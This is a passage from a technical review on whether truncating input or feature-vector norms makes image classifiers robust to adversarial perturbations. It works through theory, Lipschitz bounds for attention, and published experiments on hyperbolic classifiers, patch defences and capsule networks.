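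Batch normalisation removes this delay. For each neuron, it subtracts the average weighted sum over a batch of images and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all images shrink by a factor c, the standard deviation does too, so the factor cancels almost exactly. The small remaining effect comes from a constant added to prevent division by zero. Uniformly scaling the data therefore has almost no effect on a network trained with batch normalisation after its first layer, and the network's weights do not need to grow.

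### When large weights carry a cost

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss, a practice known as weight decay. This makes full compensation expensive. For a linear model with weights v and the penalty λ‖v‖², training on inputs cx minimises

loss(v·cx) + λ‖v‖².

Writing w = cv for the weights that act on the original input turns this into

loss(w·x) + (λ/c²)‖w‖².

Shrinking the inputs to a tenth is therefore the same as making the penalty 100 times stronger. Raising λ directly has the same effect without changing the images. In a deep bias-free network with a penalty on every layer, the layers can share the increase in weights that compensates for smaller inputs, so the penalty rises less. With five layers and c = 0.1, the total penalty needs to rise only by a factor of about 2.5.

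A fixed upper limit on each layer's norm can stop a network from restoring its old scores, but every decision rule available before scaling is still available afterwards, with the same robust radii, provided the biases may take any value. This follows from the factoring argument above, because a ReLU network that obeys the limit and receives cx gives c times the scores of another such network that receives x. Scaling therefore affects only which rule training selects.

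Galloway, Tanay and Taylor explain how the size of the weights influences which boundary training finds. A linear classifier with weights w has the same boundary as one with weights 2w, so a small norm cannot make a given boundary safer. But the logistic loss used in training depends on ‖w‖ times each image's distance from the boundary. When this product is large, correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the loss, and a few difficult images determine the boundary. When it is small, all images influence the boundary almost equally, and the weights point roughly from the average image of one class to the average of the other.

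Galloway, Tanay and Taylor tested linear classifiers on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7. A classifier from earlier work misclassified 99% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. They reduced this error to 59% by starting training from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and using weight decay, but the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. A classifier with random starting weights and a much stronger weight penalty had 64% error under attack. Both new classifiers have a different decision boundary from the earlier one, so their gain is real, but it comes from training and would remain without input-norm truncation.

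A second experiment, in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019), lengthened the input vectors directly by enlarging MNIST images from 28 to 56 and 84 pixels across. Without weight decay, a network with two hidden layers classified 66.7% of attacked images correctly at the original size, 53.2% at 56 pixels and 47.6% at 84 pixels. With a weight decay penalty chosen for each input size, it classified 87.9% correctly at both larger sizes, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Input length and weight decay therefore interact. The attack was an iterated gradient method with an l∞ limit of 0.1, and Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues note that they did not intend a formal security evaluation.

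Results on harder images are less favourable to small weights. Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with three methods that reduce layer norms. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a strong standard combination of attacks, limiting each perturbation to an l∞ norm of 1/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 37.0% accuracy under attack. The strongest weight decay reduced this to 28.2%, and the strongest setting of their own norm penalty to 20.0%. Some milder settings raised accuracy, to as much as 43.2%. At limits of 4/255 and 8/255, all the norm-penalised networks had essentially no accuracy under attack.

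Liang and Huang also measured networks made robust by adversarial training, or training on attacked images. These networks' layer norms were comparable to those of ordinary networks, or even larger. Two proofs help explain this. A ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and still have a Lipschitz constant of 0, because one layer can cancel the output of another. And if the classes lie more than twice the attack size apart, there is a network that resists every allowed attack despite an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, because it only needs to be steep far from real images. These are existence proofs, so they do not show how to train such a network.

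The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence about practical image classifiers because the attack was stronger and the task more realistic. Standard ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which may have reduced the penalties' effect by letting the networks undo the effect of smaller weights. A weight penalty can keep a network from fully compensating for truncation, but incomplete compensation does not reliably make the network more robust.

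### Random networks: the perturbation scales with the input

Several theorems describe how small a successful perturbation can be, as a fraction of the input's norm, in a network with random weights. For inputs with d coordinates, this fraction is typically about 1/√d.

A linear classifier shows where the fraction comes from. If the weight vector w points in a random direction, the score w·x typically has a size of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary, ‖x‖/√d, which is 50/100 = 0.5 for the mid-grey image. After truncation to length 1, a perturbation of about 0.01 at the network's input is enough to reach the boundary. Truncation also shrinks tangential perturbations of the original image by a factor of 50, so the attacker still needs one of length 0.5.

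In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) study fully connected networks of any width with independent Gaussian weights, and inputs of length √d or a fixed multiple of it, where d is the input dimension. They prove that one step along the gradient of the score changes the predicted sign with probability approaching 1 as d and the width grow, while the step becomes vanishingly short relative to the input. They remark that the scale of the input is unimportant for homogeneous activation functions, such as ReLU, but matters for others.

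The proof for two-layer networks also splits the gradient into a radial and a tangential part. As in a random perturbation, the radial part is smaller than the tangential part by a factor of order √d, so removing it by truncation barely weakens the attack.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position in an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) showed that they too have adversarial examples, but did not give a way to find them. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a smaller perturbation, of order ‖x‖/√d, is enough, and that this is essentially the smallest possible. A single gradient step finds such a perturbation with probability at least 95%.

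Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers, Gaussian weights at the usual starting scale and layer widths that do not grow too much. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for it too. The activation must also map zero to zero, and the network has no biases. Each input coordinate must be at most 1 in absolute value, and the step is then shorter than a constant that does not depend on d. The step is a small fraction of ‖x‖ only if most coordinates are well away from zero.

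Strong truncation violates this last condition. A 10,000-pixel image truncated to length 1 has pixel values of about 0.01, and the step guaranteed by the theorem could be as long as the image vector itself, so the theorem does not rule out some protection for such inputs. But protection is unlikely, because the permitted activation functions are nearly linear close to zero, and a nearly linear network should again have adversarial perturbations of relative size 1/√d.

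Experiments agree with the predicted proportion. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks (2020)* reports attacks on several architectures with random weights, including a residual network. The median adversarial distance, relative to the input's norm, shrank in proportion to 1/√d in the l1, l2 and l∞ norms.

All of these results concern random weights, as in a network before training. There is less evidence about trained networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that, at the start of training, the damage from a small attack grows with √d for almost all common architectures if the attack keeps a fixed size relative to the image. In its experiments, the same growth appeared after training, though stronger regularisation weakened and eventually removed it. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that certain trained two-layer ReLU networks are not robust when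 the training set has at most about √d examples. None of these theorems covers a trained network behind norm truncation.

### Confidence values and fixed thresholds do change

Truncation can change a classifier's confidence without changing any of its decisions. Most classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes and a margin of 10, the leading class gets a probability of 99.995%. If truncation divides the scores by 50, the margin falls to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. Geng and colleagues describe multiplying the input of a bias-free network as changing the temperature, the number that divides all scores before softmax.

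Truncation also lowers the confidence of wrong labels on attacked images, but it lowers the confidence of correct labels in the same way. Measuring success only by the confidence of errors may therefore be misleading. Dividing the output scores by 50 would also lower confidence on the mid-grey image, without any truncation.

The change matters when a system compares a score or a probability with a fixed threshold. For example, a face-recognition lock might open if a score exceeds 0.3. A genuine user's image with length 50 and score 0.5 opens it, but truncating the image to length 1 reduces the score to 0.01, and the lock stays shut. It also stays shut for most attackers, so the system would have fewer false acceptances and many more false rejections. The fixed threshold acts like a bias, with rejection as the default class.

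Lowering the threshold to 0.3/50 = 0.006 lets the genuine user back in, but truncation still makes one difference. In a bias-free ReLU network, it turns the score of every long input into r·F(x)/‖x‖, which does not depend on brightness. Without truncation, an impostor whose image has length 50 and score 0.2 could double the image's brightness, raise the score to 0.4 and open the lock. With truncation, both versions score 0.004 and the lock stays shut. Truncation therefore blocks attacks that pass a threshold only by making the input longer, but it gives no such protection against changes in the input's direction.

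## Which networks are less sensitive when their inputs are small?

Shrinking an input makes a decision safer when the part of the score an attacker can exploit shrinks faster than the part that supports the correct class. In a bias-free ReLU network, both parts shrink at the same rate, so shrinking the input doesn't affect how safe the decision is. The two parts can shrink at different rates in networks that multiply inputs together, such as transformers.

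### A score whose weak part shrinks faster

The function g(x) = x₁ − 20x₂³ is a simple example where truncation helps. Suppose a classifier chooses class A when g is positive. At the input (0.5, 0), g is 0.5. An attacker who changes only x₂ flips the label when 20x₂³ reaches 0.5, at x₂ ≈ 0.292.

Halving every input halves the linear term and reduces the cubic term to an eighth. The score becomes 0.5x₁ − 2.5x₂³, so the label now flips at x₂ ≈ 0.464. In general, scaling the inputs by c multiplies the linear term by c and the cubic term by c³, so the value of x₂ at which the label flips is multiplied by c^(−2/3).

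Shrinking the inputs cannot raise the robust radius above 0.5, because an attacker can also lower x₁ by 0.5, which removes the linear term and flips the label at any value of c. The shortest successful perturbation changes both coordinates, so the robust radius is smaller than the flipping point along x₂.

| Preprocessing | Label flips along x₂ at | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 0.287 |
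| Uniform scaling, c = 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.438 |
| Norm truncation, r = 0.25 | 0.642 | 0.395 |

Truncation with r = 0.25 also halves the clean input, but its robust radius is smaller than that of uniform scaling. The best attack lowers x₁ as well as moving along x₂, and lowering x₁ shortens the input, which weakens the truncation. Truncation looks stronger than uniform scaling if the attack moves only along x₂, because this lengthens the input and truncation then shrinks it more.

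Shrinking the input makes the network less robust if the two terms exchange roles. For the score 20x₁³ − x₂ at the same input, halving the inputs reduces the robust radius from 0.339 to 0.241, because the useful term shrinks faster than the other. Whether truncation helps therefore depends on the source of a network's weakness. The standard explanation of adversarial perturbations attributes this weakness to the linear behaviour of networks, in which case shrinking the inputs does not help.

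### Self-attention

Transformers contain an operation with cubic terms. They split an input into pieces, such as words or small image patches, and represent each piece by a vector, its token. Dot-product self-attention replaces each token xᵢ with a weighted average of all n tokens:

fᵢ = V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ.

A softmax turns each token's similarity scores (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k into its weights Pᵢⱼ. Q, K and V are learned matrices, and k is the number of coordinates in Qxᵢ.

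Multiplying all tokens by c multiplies the scores by c². For small c, the scores are all close to zero and every token gets a weight of about 1/n. Attention is then approximately a plain average, which is linear.

Suppose a self-attention layer has three one-number tokens, 0, s and −s, with Q, K and V all equal to 1. If an attacker moves the first token from 0 to a small value t, the first output changes by about (1 + 2s²)t/3. The t/3 term comes from averaging. The 2s²t/3 term, which is cubic in the inputs, arises because the change shifts attention towards s and away from −s. The slope with respect to t is 67 when s = 10 and 1 when s = 1.

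Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for self-attention in general. When one token is zero, it attends equally to all tokens, and the slope of its output contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. The result holds in the l1, l2 and l∞ norms, with or without biases in the scores.

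Scaling the tokens 0, 10 and −10 by 0.1 lowers the attention layer's slope from 67 to 1. It also makes the attacker's change ten times smaller, so the change's effect on the output falls by a factor of 670, while a plain average of the tokens falls only by a factor of 10. This helps if the decision depends on the average, but if it depends on which tokens receive attention, that signal shrinks too.

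### How the bound depends on the radius

If every token has length at most R, self-attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved the bound

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where A = KᵀQ/√k and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For large R the bound grows in proportion to R². They also give a second bound, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)e^(2‖A‖R²), which does not depend on the number of tokens. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improved the first bound to ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²). The table gives the values for 100 tokens when ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are both 1.

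| Largest token length R | Castin and colleagues, first bound | Yudin and colleagues | Castin and colleagues, second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,470 | 2,010 | about 10⁸⁹ |
| 1 | 38.8 | 30 | 29.6 |
| 0.1 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 1.05 |

Reducing R from 10 to 1 lowers the first two bounds by factors of 89 and 67. When R is below 1, they level off near a multiple of √n, but the second bound of Castin and colleagues keeps falling to ‖V‖, the exact constant at zero, where attention is a plain average. Shrinking the tokens further doesn't lower this bound, because only the linear part is left.

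Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Hu and colleagues for a ball of radius δ around an input X. The bound is proportional to (‖X‖ + δ)², so it falls to zero as the input and the ball shrink, but the true constant at zero is ‖V‖. The formula as quoted therefore cannot hold near the origin, and using it there would greatly exaggerate the benefit of truncation.

Castin and colleagues measured how the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers grows with the number of tokens, n, in BERT and in a GPT-2 model with random weights. It grew roughly like n^(1/4) on ordinary text and like √n, the worst rate their bound allows, on sequences they constructed to be sensitive. For GPT-2, they needed token vectors with norms up to 100 to see the √n rate, compared with about 28 for real text, and smaller norms gave slower growth. This fits the idea that attention is less sensitive when token norms are small,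 but they did not test attacks on a classifier.

### When shrinking makes attention more sensitive

The R² growth describes the worst inputs. Castin and colleagues proved that, for almost any fixed sequence, scaling up all the tokens far enough makes each token attend to a single token. The local Lipschitz constant is then at most √n‖V‖, however large the token norms, because attention has saturated and small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights.

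Shrinking the inputs can undo this saturation. Suppose a token attends mainly to one of two others, whose scores differ by 10, and an attacker reduces the difference to 6. The larger attention weight falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. If the token vectors are half as long, the score differences are a quarter as large, so the same attack reduces the difference from 2.5 to 1.5 and the larger weight from 92% to 82%. The order of the two scores is as hard to reverse as before, but the output mixes in much more of the wrong token.

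Yudin and colleagues made this dependence explicit. Their main bound on the local constant is

‖V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ m),

where P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of tokens and m is the steepest slope of the softmax at the current scores. The slope m is at most 1/2, which it reaches when two tokens share all the attention equally. It is close to zero when one token has all the attention, and small when many tokens share it evenly. Truncation lowers ‖X‖² but may raise m, so its net effect on the bound can go either way.

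### What a bounded input can guarantee

Later work still assumes bounded inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard self-attention require this assumption. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the step size needed depends on the range of the inputs. Truncation could supply such a range for the first layer.

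Kim and colleagues considered bounding the inputs, but noted that the resulting Lipschitz constant could be too large to be useful, and that each later layer receives inputs from a different range, which depends on the weights before it. They instead replaced the dot products with squared distances and used the same matrix for Q and K, which gives a finite constant for inputs of any norm. With a fixed learning rate, these networks trained stably with up to 18 layers, whereas ordinary transformers failed beyond 10.

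The bounds for complete transformers show how serious the first difficulty is. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound below 10, and the model correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large provides no useful guarantee, though the network's actual sensitivity may be far lower.

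### Layers that undo earlier scaling

Most transformers also contain layers that rescale each token to a fixed length, often just before attention. A common one, RMSNorm, maps a token x with d coordinates to √d·x/‖x‖ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Multiplying x by any positive c doesn't change the output, because c cancels in x/‖x‖.

If a layer such as RMSNorm directly follows truncation and acts on the same vector, it cancels the truncation exactly. With learned factors of 1, RMSNorm maps (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13), whether or not truncation first shortened it to (0.6, 0.8). It maps the perturbed input (3.4, 3.7) to (0.96, 1.04) in both cases. Truncation multiplies a small tangential perturbation by r/ρ, where r is the truncation radius and ρ is the input's length. RMSNorm then multiplies it by √d/r, where d is the input's dimension. The product is √d/ρ, which does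 not depend on r.

LayerNorm, the other common choice, subtracts the average of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which also cancels any factor common to all the coordinates. Castin and colleagues point out that the range of inputs reaching attention then depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters. Truncating the image therefore cannot shrink this range. For RMSNorm followed by attention, their bound applies with R = 1 once Q, K and V absorb the learned factors.

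The cancellation is incomplete when the network adds something to the tokens before normalising them, as many transformers do with a vector that marks each token's position. Truncation shrinks the image content but not this vector, so strong truncation makes images hard for the network to distinguish, much as large biases do.

Skip connections can also preserve some of the scaling. In a common design, a block computes X + f(norm(X)), where f is attention. If truncation multiplies X by 0.02, the block computes 0.02X + f(norm(X)). The attention output keeps its full size, while the direct copy of the input is 50 times smaller. This can change predictions, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a shift towards the correct class.

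During training, batch normalisation cancels a scaling factor common to all its inputs. Afterwards, it usually divides by standard deviations stored during training, which do not adjust when truncation reduces an image's norm. Adding truncation to a trained network can therefore change its predictions.

### Local bounds and capped activations

A Lipschitz bound for a small region can be much lower than a global one, because many neurons have constant output within the region. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this to train networks in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. For each image, they compute the lowest and highest value that every neuron's weighted sum can take under the allowed perturbations. If a ReLU neuron's highest value is zero or less, its output stays at zero, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and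 its column from the matrix after it. The local bound is the product of the reduced matrices' norms. Deleting rows or columns never increases a matrix's norm, so the local bound is at most the global bound.

To remove more neurons, Huang and colleagues capped each ReLU at a learned threshold θ. A capped neuron's output stays at θ while its weighted sum is above θ, so the neuron can be left out of the bound there, just as it can when its output stays at zero. This let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10, their method certified correct predictions for 54.3% of images against Euclidean perturbations of length 36/255. Another capped activation, based on the larger and smaller of two inputs, raised this to 60.7%.

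Truncation can be counterproductive when neurons cap their output, because it can move large inputs out of the range where the output is constant. Consider a neuron that computes 4x₁ and caps the result at 1. At x₁ = 0.5 the weighted sum is 2, so the output stays at 1 unless an attacker lowers x₁ by more than 0.25. If truncation reduces x₁ to 0.15, the sum is 0.6, which is below the cap, so every small change in x₁ changes the output.

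Neurons with negative biases respond in the opposite way. The neuron max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) has a weight vector of length 5, so it outputs zero for any input of length 0.2 or less. Truncation with r = 0.2 therefore switches it off for every input, which removes it from the bound but also means it carries no information about the image.

### A ball around the origin is not a ball around an image

The table's bounds for attention apply to a ball around the origin, which contains the shortened inputs of all classes. A robustness certificate for one image only needs a bound over a ball around that image, and this bound can be very different.

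The score x₁ − 20x₂³ has no global Lipschitz constant, because the cubic term becomes steeper without limit. Truncation with r = 0.25 confines the inputs to a ball around the origin, where the constant is 3.88. The clean input (0.5, 0) scores 0.25 after truncation, and dividing this by 3.88 certifies a radius of 0.064. The true robust radius is 0.395, so truncation makes a certificate possible, but a very loose one.

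A ball around the image itself usually gives a better result, but its size limits the certificate. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, state the rule for a classifier that adds random noise between its early and late layers. If R is the certified radius of the late layers and L(γ) is the local constant of the early layers within distance γ of the image, the whole classifier has a certified radius of at least

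max over γ of min(R/L(γ), γ).

The same reasoning applies to the cubic score, with the clean score of 0.5 in place of R. Within distance 0.1 of (0.5, 0), the constant is 1.17. Dividing 0.5 by 1.17 gives 0.43, but the constant doesn't apply to changes larger than 0.1. Within distance 0.3, the constant is 5.49 and the certified radius is only 0.09. The best choice of distance, γ ≈ 0.197, certifies a radius of 0.197, while the true radius is 0.287. Uniform scaling by 0.5 raises the best certificate to 0.299 and the true radius to 0.438, so the higher certificate reflects a real improvement in this example.

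A Lipschitz bound can fall without the decision becoming safer. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compute certified upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant within a ball around any chosen point. As they shrink the ball, the bound approaches the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre. The bound becomes more accurate, but the network and its robust radius stay the same. In the cubic example, the slope at the centre is exactly 1, which would suggest a robust radius of 0.5 if one ignored the size of the ball.

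Truncation also brings the perturbed versions of an image with a large norm closer together, so a local bound covers a smaller region and can be tighter. This gain must be weighed against the smaller margin.

Yudin and colleagues tested whether lowering a network's local Lipschitz constants makes it more robust. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 with a penalty on the softmax slope, which considerably reduced these constants. Accuracy under a PGD attack with an l∞ limit of 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with a limit of 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

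## What happened when networks limited the length of their feature vectors?

A feature vector is a list of numbers that a layer inside a network computes from an image. Several research groups have limited the length, or norm, of these vectors and then attacked the networks. Their experiments are the nearest evidence on input-norm truncation, although they changed internal features rather than the input image. A limited search of preprints found no test of norm truncation at the input of an ordinary classifier. The closest match by name, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, concerns a different operation.

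The length of an image is fixed before the network receives it, but training determines the length of a feature vector. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with perturbations added to hidden layers. When nothing limited the neurons' outputs, training made the outputs very large, so the perturbations became small by comparison. A limit on feature length prevents this, so it can change what a network learns.

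### Clipped hyperbolic classifiers

The clipped hyperbolic classifiers of Guo, Wang and colleagues use the same formula as norm truncation. An ordinary network turns the image into a feature vector, truncation shortens it to a length of at most r, and the smooth tanh map then places it inside the unit ball. The ball represents hyperbolic space, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. A feature vector of length r lands at a hyperbolic distance of 2r from the centre. The last layer chooses a class based on the point's distances to curved boundaries inside the ball.

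The limit keeps the points away from the edge of the ball, where gradients vanish. Training pushes points towards the edge because moving a point further from the class boundary makes the correct class more probable. The gradient used in training contains the factor (1 − ‖h‖²)²/4, where h is the point in the ball. For a feature vector of length 1, this factor is 18% of its value at the centre. For one of length 5, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of that value. If a misclassified image's point is near the edge, training therefore hardly moves it, however large the loss.

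With r = 1, every point stays within 0.76 of the centre. The "unclipped" networks also had a limit, r = 15, to avoid numerical errors, so the experiments compare a tight limit with a loose one. On CIFAR-10, the tight limit raised clean accuracy from 88.8% to 94.8%, the same as a Euclidean network, which has an ordinary last layer. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 65.7% to 68.5%, still below the Euclidean network's 69.8%. A penalty on the length of h worked less well than the hard limit and reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Making r too small reduced accuracy, especially on the harder datasets.

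Guo and colleagues then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and PGD. On MNIST, the limit on the change to each pixel ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method and from 0.05 to 0.2 for PGD, which took 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 7 steps, with limits of 0.8/255, 1.6/255 and 3.2/255. The tightly limited network was more accurate than the Euclidean one in every case, although Guo and colleagues plotted the accuracies without listing them.

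They did list accuracies for a further test on MNIST. They trained each network on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.05, then tested it against the same method at larger values of ε. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 94.5 | 67.9 | 42.2 |
| Hyperbolic, r = 15 | 81.1 | 46.6 | 17.2 |
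| Hyperbolic, r = 1 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 46.3 |

The tight limit improved the hyperbolic network at every attack size, but the hyperbolic network outperformed the Euclidean one only at ε = 0.2 and above. Guo and colleagues also found that adversarial training generally gave hyperbolic and Euclidean networks similar robust accuracy.

They suggested that the limit might reduce adversarial noise as it passed through the network, but left a systematic explanation to future work. Damping alone cannot explain the gain, because truncating the input to a linear last layer without biases would not change any decision. The hyperbolic boundaries need not pass through the centre of the ball, so they can act like biases and allow truncation to change the decision.

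Better training could account for much of the gain over the loosely limited network. Before adversarial training, that network classified only 94.4% of clean MNIST images correctly, compared with 99.1% for the tightly limited one. The tightly limited network differs from the Euclidean network in both feature length and the geometry of the last layer. Testing a Euclidean network with the same limit would separate the two effects.

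The attacks were also weak by current standards. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and the largest perturbation on CIFAR-10 was less than half the 8/255 now common there. Both attacks follow gradients, so they cannot rule out gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. The results show some resistance to simple attacks, but they do not establish a larger robust radius.

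### Clipping the features of an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image, such as a printed sticker, that causes a network to misclassify the image. The attacker can choose any pixels inside the patch but cannot change anything outside it. A universal patch works on many images and at many positions. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that universal patches produce unusually long feature vectors, and they based a defence on this.

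The last convolutional layer of a typical image network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. The network averages these vectors before it chooses a class. A small adversarial patch mainly affects the vectors near it, so it has to make those few vectors long enough to outweigh the others.

Suppose a grid has 49 vectors, 48 of which have length 1 and support "dog", while the one at the patch supports "toaster". If each vector counts in proportion to its length, "toaster" scores higher than "dog" only if the patch's vector is longer than 48.

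A real patch affects several neighbouring vectors, so each can be shorter. For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues estimated that a successful patch must change at least one vector by 2.2 times the average length of the clean vectors. The measured change exceeded this estimate in 99.2% of the images they tested. The average ratio also rose through the network, from 1.05 in an early block to 3.39 in the last.

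Feature norm clipping truncates the norm of each vector in the grid separately. The truncation radius is α times the average vector length in the grid, with α usually between 1 and 1.2. If the patch vector in the example has length 50, the average length is 2, so α = 1.1 gives a radius of 2.2. Clipping shortens the patch vector to 2.2 and leaves the other 48 unchanged, so "dog" wins by 48 to 2.2.

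Limiting the length of feature vectors changes the network's decision because it reduces the patch's weight relative to the rest of the image. Norm truncation at the input cannot do this, since it multiplies the patch and its surroundings by the same factor. Clipping each pixel separately at the input would not help much either. No pixel can be brighter than white, so a patch cannot stand out there as strongly as it does in the deeper layers.

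Yu and colleagues inserted the clipping step after the blocks of networks that others had already trained. They then passed the training data through the networks to update the stored batch normalisation statistics, without retraining the weights. Clipping increased ResNet-50's computation by about 5%.

The attacks were white-box, and the attacker optimised each patch against the network with clipping in place. The table gives accuracy in per cent under LaVAN, a method for making patches. The original Adversarial Patch method gave nearly the same results.

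| Network and dataset | Clean, no clipping | Clean, with clipping | Attacked, no clipping | Attacked, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 59.5 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 77.9 | 74.3 | 0.3 | 59.0 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.6 | 65.5 | 4.8 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 54.9 |

Clipping lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points. PatchGuard, an earlier defence that looks for suspicious regions in the feature grid, had only 31.6% accuracy under attack with ResNet-50, though it matched clipping on CIFAR-10. With local gradient smoothing, which alters the input image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.6% once the attacker took the defence into account. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on images with blocked-out regions reached 44.8% accuracy, and adding clipping raised that to 67.3%.

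The protection was weaker against attacks that didn't match its assumptions. With α = 1, ResNet-50 kept 58.3% accuracy against universal patches but only 50.6% against patches made for a single image. A patch four times as wide as it was high reduced accuracy to 55.4%, because its influence spread over more of the feature grid.

These are strong results for patches, since the attacker optimised through the defence. They do not carry over to small changes spread across the whole image. Such changes alter many feature vectors slightly instead of making a few very long, so the explanation for the defence's success against patches does not apply.

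### Capsule networks

Capsule networks limit vector lengths throughout their capsule layers. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain object is present, and its direction describes the object's properties. A function called squash keeps the length between 0 and 1 without changing the direction. It has the form

squash(s) = (‖s‖²/(1 + ‖s‖²)) · s/‖s‖.

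A vector of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 5 to 0.96. Short lengths are roughly squared, as under the power map with k = 2, while long ones level off near 1, as under truncation.

The damping formulas for maps that change only length imply that squash passes at most 65% of any small perturbation of a capsule vector. If damping alone made decisions robust, capsule networks should resist attacks well.

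Frosst and colleagues stated in 2018 that capsule networks withstand white-box attacks better than other designs. However, *CapsAttacks* (2019) cites an earlier study, by Yoon in 2017, which found that capsule networks were not immune to adversarial perturbations.

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) compared capsule and convolutional networks with nearly equal clean accuracy on each of four datasets. They measured how long the successful perturbations were, without setting a perturbation budget. The table gives the average Euclidean length for the convolutional network first and the capsule network second. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

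| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradient-based optimisation to find a short perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class. The boundary attack needs no gradients and moves along the edge of the region where the network is wrong. Both attacks needed shorter perturbations for the capsule network on every dataset except MNIST. DeepFool, however, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary, made the capsule network look about twice as robust on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

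DeepFool probably overestimates the size of the perturbation needed to fool the capsule network. It accepts any wrong class, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack had to reach a randomly chosen one, so DeepFool should find shorter perturbations. It did so for the convolutional network on all four datasets, but for the capsule network only on CIFAR-10. On the other three datasets, the Carlini–Wagner attack found shorter perturbations for the capsule network.

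The universal attack looks for a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. Capsules again seemed more robust, since the perturbations for SVHN had an average length of 8.59 on the capsule network and 2.46 on the convolutional network. But Michels and colleagues found that the shorter universal perturbations computed on convolutional networks also worked on capsule networks, which suggests that the direct attack on the capsules had missed shorter perturbations. They concluded that capsule networks are not in general more robust, although the figures don't rule out an advantage on MNIST.

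A later attack exploited the way capsule networks combine their vectors. Each capsule predicts, or votes for, the outputs of capsules in the next layer. Dynamic routing then repeatedly adjusts the weight of each vote according to how well that vote agrees with the result. These repeated adjustments make it slow to compute an attack through the whole network.

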